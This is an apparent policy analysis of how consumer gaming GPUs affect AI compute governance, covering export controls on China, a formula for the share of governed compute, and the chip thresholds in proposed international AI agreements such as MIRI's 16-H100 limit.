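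- **Massive investment:** the buyer spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. Grunewald calls this implausible, because imports on that scale would probably lead BIS to intervene, and treats it as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement:** the buyer has less access to legal imports and gets some of the cards through illicit trade.

A well-funded effort could acquire hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could reduce that number by roughly a factor of three. By the estimate used here, only about 1.6 million RTX 5090s are in use worldwide, so buying a million top cards within a year or two would absorb much of the world's supply, and NVIDIA and BIS would probably notice.

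IAPS found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data center GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. At launch prices of $1,599 for an RTX 4090 and $25,000 for an H100, the RTX 4090 has 5.2 times the FP16 throughput per dollar with FP16 accumulation and 2.6 times with FP32 accumulation. Only the first figure falls within the IAPS range.

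Grunewald estimated that data center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035, mainly because of their higher arithmetic rates and memory bandwidth. If the estimate compares single chips, a gaming card at a tenth of the price would still do more than three times as much training per dollar in 2025, and about twice as much in 2035 at the same relative price. The buyer would also have to pay for the extra servers, electricity and networking.

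According to the study, drivers, card size and warranties would likely cause practical problems, but these would be manageable with enough engineering. The study concludes that a stockpile could be used to replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, quickly. Within five years, the stockpile could also be used to train a model with as much computing power as Grunewald expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5.

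The arithmetic behind the GPT-4 claim is correct. Training GPT-4 probably took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and 100,000 RTX 4090s running at 30% of their peak rate would take about 47 days to do that much computation. But no published test has used a cluster close to that size, and its real efficiency could be much lower than 30%.

Even so, Grunewald estimated that the stockpile would provide at most about a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips. He expected the incentive to use gaming cards to depend mainly on how many AI chips China could make, but also on smuggling and foreign cloud services.

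For this reason, the study does not recommend banning gaming cards. It advises BIS to keep the data center test for now, because chip designers can work around almost any purely technical definition. It also recommends that BIS refuse the license exception to blacklisted organizations and for any future gaming card highly suitable for large AI jobs. Grunewald also suggests that GPU makers void the warranties of gaming cards used in data centers and make their gaming and data center products more distinct.

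### The forecasts against events since 2024

Chinese developers matched GPT-4 without a stockpile of gaming cards. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a data center chip that NVIDIA made for China under the 2022 rule. The model needed much less computation than GPT-4, so "replicating GPT-4" took much less hardware than it had seemed to require.

Sales of NVIDIA's H20 are more direct evidence of what Chinese buyers want. NVIDIA designed the chip to comply with the 2023 rule. It performs 148 TFLOP/s in dense FP16, less than an RTX 4090 does even when the 4090 uses FP32 accumulation, and its TPP is less than half the 4090's. But it has 96 GB of memory, 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and fast NVLink connections. NVIDIA reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, even though the US government began requiring a license for the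 chip during that quarter.

Gaming cards cost much less per FLOP/s, so this demand is hard to explain by peak arithmetic performance. The demand would make sense if buyers mainly want to serve large models to many users. Better software support and NVIDIA's license terms may also have contributed.

Grunewald expected Chinese chips to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards, but Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches roughly 780 TFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, nearly four times as much as an RTX 5090 with FP32 accumulation. But supply was limited, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

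Kessler's figure can be used to roughly check Grunewald's one-fifth ceiling. If all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 158,000 H100s. Ten years of production at that rate would come to 1.6 million H100e, and a fifth of that equals about 1.5 million RTX 5090s. The ceiling is therefore plausible for a stockpile of up to about 1.5 million cards, even if Chinese production never grows. A larger stockpile would exceed a fifth unless production grows.

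The gap between gaming cards and the best data center chips has also widened faster than the study's figures suggest. NVIDIA's B200, which became widely available in 2025, has about 12 times the dense FP16 rate of an RTX 5090 with FP32 accumulation, and about six times its 8-bit rate. This doesn't refute Grunewald's factors of three and five, which may describe average hardware rather than the newest models. But a buyer who can get current data center chips and chooses gaming cards instead gives up much more performance than those factors suggest.

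The January 2026 rule further weakened the case for a stockpile, because one H200 has nearly five times the arithmetic rate of an RTX 5090. But the rule only lets exporters apply for case-by-case review of H200 sales to China, and it doesn't show how many H200s arrived there.

By the end of 2026, China's supply of NVIDIA computing power was tightening again. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports shortages of both computing power to rent abroad and cards that comply with the rules. NVIDIA's partners face a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and the black market price of a B300 rack has risen to $2.8 million. The new rule on remote access restricts supply further.

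Under these conditions, Grunewald's study would predict more interest in gaming cards, at least until Chinese chipmakers can fill the gap. The computing power involved would still be limited. The estimated 1.6 million RTX 5090s worldwide have about as much computing power as 340,000 H100s, which is less than 1% of the total for dedicated AI chips sold worldwide by September 2026.

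## How the share of governed compute changes when consumer GPUs are counted

Suppose a law or register covers 80% of the world's dedicated AI chips. If consumer GPUs count at their full rate, it would have covered about 37% of global AI computing power at the end of 2024 and about 63% in September 2026. The increase comes entirely from growth in dedicated chips, since the law or register covers 80% of them at both dates.

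How much a gaming card's FLOP/s should count is a matter of judgment, and it depends on whether the card is used to train a large model or run a small one. Most people who design AI agreements leave consumer GPUs out, which is easy to defend for rules aimed at thousands of chips. But some proposed limits are far lower, and 38 RTX 5090s are enough to cross one of them.

### The coverage formula

Governed compute is computing power that falls under a given rule, such as a register, an inspection scheme or an export license. Its share of the total is

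coverage share = G ÷ (D + wC)

Here G is governed capacity, D is the capacity of all dedicated AI chips, and C is the capacity of all consumer GPUs, each in H100e at the same precision. The weight w is the value given to one FLOP/s on a consumer GPU relative to one on a dedicated chip. Setting w to 0 excludes consumer GPUs, and setting it to 1 counts them in full.

As an illustration with invented round numbers, let G = 12, D = 15 and C = 10 million H100e:

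- w = 0: 12 ÷ 15 = 80%
- w = 0.2: 12 ÷ 17 ≈ 71%
- w = 1: 12 ÷ 25 = 48%

A supporter of the rule could report 80% and a critic 48%, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly.

Dividing everything by D gives a more useful form:

coverage share = (G ÷ D) ÷ (1 + w × C ÷ D)

Counting consumer GPUs lowers the governed share by a factor that depends only on w and the ratio of consumer to dedicated capacity. In the example, that ratio is 0.67.

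The formula assumes that G contains only dedicated chips. If a rule also covers some consumer cards, their capacity must also be multiplied by w in the numerator. Otherwise, the governed share could exceed 100% for a rule that covered every chip.

### Coverage with current estimates

Extrapolation from Epoch AI's sales data puts dedicated chips at about 44 million H100e now, and the central estimate for consumer GPUs is 12.2 million. A rule covering 80% of dedicated chips would govern 35.2 million H100e. That is 63% of total compute (35.2 ÷ 56.2) if consumer GPUs count in full, or 76% if they are weighted at w = 0.2.

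The table applies the same 80% rule to other dates.

| Date | Consumer ÷ dedicated | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 6 to 9 | 80% | 29–37% | 8–12% |
| End of 2023 | 3.6 | 80% | 46% | 17% |
| End of 2024 | 1.15 | 80% | 65% | 37% |
| End of 2025 | 0.53 | 80% | 72% | 52% |
| September 2026 | 0.28 | 80% | 76% | 63% |
| September 2027, projected | 0.12 | 80% | 78% | 71% |

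At the end of 2023, the share of governed compute differed by 63 percentage points depending on whether consumer GPUs were ignored or counted fully. The difference is now 17 points and is projected to be 9 in 2027. That projection assumes that quarterly sales of dedicated chips keep growing 2.5-fold a year, which is You's figure for the period since 2024. If that growth slows, consumer GPUs will matter for longer.

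Uncertainty about the number and speed of consumer GPUs affects the governed share almost as much as the weight w does. With w = 1, the low estimate of consumer compute, 6.7 million H100e, gives a share of 69%, and the high estimate, 19 million, gives 56%. Varying the dedicated total between 39 and 49 million moves the share only between 61% and 64%.

Even a rule that covered every dedicated chip would reach only 78% of total compute at w = 1. Adding the RTX 4090 and 5090, the two gaming cards that US export rules cover, would barely raise that share, because those in use amount to only about 0.66 million H100e. The rest of the gap consists of ordinary gaming cards, most of which those rules don't cover.

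The 80% is an assumption, and no existing register covers that much. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. (The paper calls these chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count of about 20 million H100e for the end of 2025, so the unit is probably H100e.) A register of every chip with a known owner would have covered 78% of dedicated capacity. Counting the consumer GPUs of that date in full lowers this share to 51%.

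Inspectors need to know where chips are as well as who owns them. Epoch AI had located the facilities for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large, visible facilities. Counting consumer GPUs lowers that share to 10%.

### What the weight stands for

A weight of 0.2 is high for training. The table gives the weight for several uses, calculated from the estimates of memory, efficiency and participation. The last column gives the coverage of the same 80% rule in September 2026.

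| Use of consumer GPUs | What counts | Weight | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training over the internet | 1% of owners, 8 hours a day, half the efficiency of a data center | 0.002 | 80% |
| Training over the internet | All owners, with the same hours and efficiency | 0.17 | 76% |
| Training in one place | Only RTX 4090s and 5090s, at full value | 0.05 | 79% |
| Running a 27-billion-parameter model for one user | Memory bandwidth of cards with 24 GB or more | 0.16 | 77% |
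| Running an 8-billion-parameter model for one user | Memory bandwidth of GPUs with 8 GB or more | 2.5 | 48% |

A weight near 0.2 for training would be justified only if every GPU owner in the world took part for eight hours a day. Plausible training weights lower coverage by at most four percentage points.

For small models, the weight on gaming cards is well above 1 because these cards have high memory bandwidth relative to their FLOP/s. A rule meant to control who can run an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore fail to cover about half of the relevant capacity, even if 80% of dedicated chips were registered.

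These weights are rough. The training weights assume that dedicated chips are always available, and the inference weights depend on guesses about how many cards have each amount of memory. But the gap between 0.002 and 2.5 is so large that better data wouldn't produce one weight suitable for every purpose.

### The case for leaving consumer GPUs out

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) recommends excluding consumer-scale computing from governance, partly because of concerns about privacy and the concentration of power. It also argues that individuals cannot afford the largest training runs. At the cloud prices of the time, renting enough chips for 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $100 million.

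One estimate puts data center AI chips at less than 1% of the high-end chips (those made with a process of 7 nanometers or finer) produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule restricted to data center AI chips would leave almost all computers and phones unaffected, which is a strong argument for restricting it this way.

The one-in-400,000 figure is good evidence that a rule would be unobtrusive, but it is weaker evidence about coverage because it is based on the number of chips, not their computing power. The figure would be the same even if the rule missed nearly all the world's computing power. The high-end group also leaves out many of the gaming cards of the time, since NVIDIA's RTX 30 series used an 8-nanometer process. In 2022, consumer GPUs had at least six times as much FP16 throughput as dedicated chips. A rule covering every dedicated chip would have reached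 only 10% to 15% of the combined total.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose equipping AI chips with a secure processor that can prove how each chip is used. They conclude that governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs from this requirement, even though they consider the best gaming cards arguably more cost-effective for AI than data center GPUs.

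Aarne and Petrie's argument is mostly about detection. A state or large company that used gaming cards on a large scale would have to hide them from data center inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. The supply is also limited, so anyone buying a large fraction would be conspicuous. Criminals or terrorists could still get small amounts of computing power from gaming cards, enough for fine-tuning and inference. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be tolerable because such people wouldn't have the parameters of the most powerful models.

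The exemption would depend on governments making reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters and to prevent stockpiling. Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to document a random sample of sales, or putting a small tax on fast networking features. They see little point in adding controls to new consumer cards, because recalling the old ones would be impractical.

The supply argument holds at the scale of frontier training, because matching 100,000 H100s at FP16 with FP32 accumulation takes about 470,000 RTX 5090s, or 30% of the estimated number in use. The argument is much weaker for matching 10,000 H100s, which takes 3% of the estimated RTX 5090s in use, and it doesn't apply to a buyer who wants fifty cards.

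The argument about access to models is weaker now than when it was first made, because it depends on developers keeping the parameters of powerful models secret. Anyone can download open models, and the best ones that fit on a gaming card have lagged frontier models by roughly a year or less. Exempting consumer GPUs therefore means accepting that their owners can run and modify fairly capable models.

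Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer GPUs, but they don't argue that this is safe. They analyze only AI accelerators and leave it to further research whether other chips could be used to violate an agreement.

That limit makes their problem easier. They consider it feasible to track new AI chips because few companies make the key parts. For example, three firms produce high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used in frontier chips. Gaming cards use neither that memory nor that packaging, so inspectors who watched only those two steps would miss them. To track gaming cards, inspectors would have to monitor the fabrication of the graphics chips and all the board makers and shops that handle the cards afterwards.

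### The case for caution

The main worry about leaving consumer GPUs out is that someone might pool enough of them to train AI models effectively. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that effective training on pooled gaming GPUs would be a major problem for verification, and that trying to prevent it could be a major problem for privacy. They cite cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for pooling, but they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice any large attempt.

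Cryptocurrency mining shows that GPU owners will join a computing pool if it pays. But the AI training runs done on home computers so far are better evidence about training, and they have been small.

Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer GPUs, and in early 2024 they called massively decentralized training technically infeasible. But they also wrote that no basic fact rules out training on many linked gaming GPUs, and they doubt that the loss of performance would deter a determined actor. If consumer and industrial AI compute became hard to separate, they would expect governments to rely more on other tools.

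Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Matching the speed of those H100s would take about 47,000 RTX 5090s, and the cards alone would draw 27 megawatts. A cluster of gaming cards in one building is therefore easier to find than an equally fast H100 cluster. Leaving the cards in people's homes hides them from satellites, but then the data has to travel over home internet connections.

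In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have as much computing power as 33 H100s. To verify how someone uses a few tens of AI chips, inspectors would therefore also have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. This is why they limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

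The ratio of RTX 4090s to H100s here is based on 8-bit integer operations. For training at FP16 with FP32 accumulation, 100 RTX 4090s equal only about 17 H100s. The choice of precision therefore changes the threshold at which consumer hardware starts to be covered by a factor of two, but a threshold of a few dozen H100s covers it either way.

Baker and colleagues also avoid tying their definition to current chips, because computing power that needs an industrial cluster today may fit in consumer hardware later. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,100 in 2024. Keeping a particular capability out of reach may therefore require lowering a threshold that is well above consumer hardware today.

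### MIRI's limit of 16 H100s

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted an agreement with an unusually low threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. It would also require owners to keep every large enough group of AI chips in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

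A group is large enough if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power (a total processing performance, or TPP, above 253,184) or memory (more than 1,280 GB on the chips). The table shows how many cards that takes.

| Card | To exceed the TPP limit | To exceed 16 H100s at FP16 with FP32 accumulation | To exceed 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 48 | 96 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 refitted with 48 GB | 48 | 96 | 27 |
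| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 38 | 76 | 41 |
| RTX PRO 6000 workstation card (96 GB) | 32 | 32 | 14 |

The draft adds up TPP, so 48 RTX 4090s or 38 RTX 5090s would cross the threshold. The FP16 column is included because TPP uses gaming cards' rate with FP16 accumulation, which makes them count for more toward the threshold.

The memory limit matters most for workstation cards. Fourteen RTX PRO 6000s can do only about as much arithmetic as seven H100s, but their memory would require them to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues included the limit to prevent illicit distributed training, but it covers only memory on the chips, so owners could partly get around it by offloading data to the PC's main memory.

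The threshold of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak FP8 rate would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Forty-eight RTX 4090s would take about twice as long if their FP8 rate with FP32 accumulation is 330 TFLOP/s, the lower of NVIDIA's two published figures. The threshold is therefore somewhat stricter for gaming cards than the training limits require.

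They also argue that the limit would hardly affect hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. Crossing the limit with gaming cards is much cheaper, since 48 RTX 4090s cost about $77,000 at their launch price, excluding the computers that house them. That is still far more than most hobbyists spend, but a university lab or a small rental company could easily own that many.

The draft doesn't settle whether those owners would be breaking the agreement, because it leaves the definition of AI chips open. Its main text defines them as chips designed primarily for AI, but also lists GPUs and says the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. An annex would have to settle the details. The accompanying notes are broader. They say that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and they would require monitoring for any group of chips above the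 limit that could train or run AI models.

The broad reading would cover some odd cases, because the draft treats chips in the same place as one cluster even if nobody has connected them. A gaming café with 38 RTX 5090s would need to become a declared facility. Read literally, the draft would also require this of a shop with 38 of them in its stockroom. The narrow reading has a worse problem, because it would let someone build a cluster of thousands of gaming cards without declaring it.

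Under either reading, nearly all home users stay below the threshold, since one RTX 5090 has about 0.42 H100s' worth of TPP. Including gaming cards in the definition would add very little to G in the coverage formula, and most of the world's 12 million H100e of consumer GPUs would remain outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues seem content with that. They doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

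The exception is a home user who joins a pool, because the draft also counts chips as a cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. Pluralis-8B, the 2026 training run on volunteers' machines, would probably have qualified, since its useful output matched about 23 H100s. It also used 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, three times the level at which the draft requires inspectors' approval. Each contributor could have been far below the limit and still have taken part in an undeclared cluster.

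A version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent. If the threshold applies to each chip, no current gaming card qualifies. If it applies to the whole purchase, three RTX 4090s just exceed it, but a buyer could avoid notice by ordering two at a time.

Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, which limit a cluster's speed, are much less likely to reach consumer hardware. One starts regulating at 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 480 RTX 5090s, and the other at 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 4,800. Their outright bans start at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s. Reaching the higher ban would take about 480,000 cards, so counting gaming cards makes almost no practical difference to that rule.

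### When a share is the wrong measure

A coverage share can mislead if the danger comes from a use that needs a fixed amount of compute. Scher and colleagues argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as on their proportion. They are responding to the argument that monitoring only new AI chips is enough because these will soon far outnumber existing ones.

With consumer GPUs counted in full, the share of computing power covered by the 80% rule rises from 52% at the end of 2025 to a projected 71% in September 2027. Over the same period, the computing power outside the rule grows from 14.5 million to about 37 million H100e. Someone looking only at the share would conclude that control was improving, even though the computing power available for a violation had more than doubled.

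Training a model with 10^24 FLOP, the draft agreement's limit, would take less than 0.1% of the RTX 5090s in use. About 1,400 cards could do it in 100 days at 40% of their peak rate. Renting them would cost about $1 million at the estimated price of $0.31 per card per hour. They would draw 0.8 megawatts, far too little for satellites to identify the building reliably. The 40% rate is an assumption, because published tests on gaming cards in one place have used fewer than 100 cards, but even at 20% the same job would need less than 0.2% of the RTX 5090s in use.

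If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model of the same quality would need only about 50 cards three years later. That would be close to MIRI's limit for undeclared clusters. Scher and colleagues expect consumer computers to eventually become dangerous if this trend continues, which is one reason they also want to restrict research on better algorithms.

Aarne and Petrie conclude differently from the same trend that, because better algorithms also help the organizations with the most compute, those organizations should stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defense. Sastry and colleagues similarly say that the damage to compute governance depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter more. The share of governed compute is informative for a country that mainly wants to know whether a rival could overtake it. It is nearly irrelevant to preventing a pandemic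 that one group could start with a modest model, because no one benefits from a defense until it exists and works.

Even for a fixed task, a share can help show how much compute a rule misses. Baker and colleagues point out that a small fraction of all AI compute could go undetected within the measurement error of a verification system. One percent of today's dedicated chips is 440,000 H100e, enough for 27,500 clusters at MIRI's limit, so a reported coverage of 99% would be a reason to find out where the remaining 1% is.

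Under the 80% rule, the ungoverned compute consists of about 8.8 million H100e of dedicated chips and 12.2 million H100e of consumer GPUs. The consumer part is larger but much harder to use for a single purpose. Ten thousand unregistered H100s in one building could be used for a training run right away. Matching their peak rate with average consumer GPUs would take about 350,000 cards, most of them in different homes.
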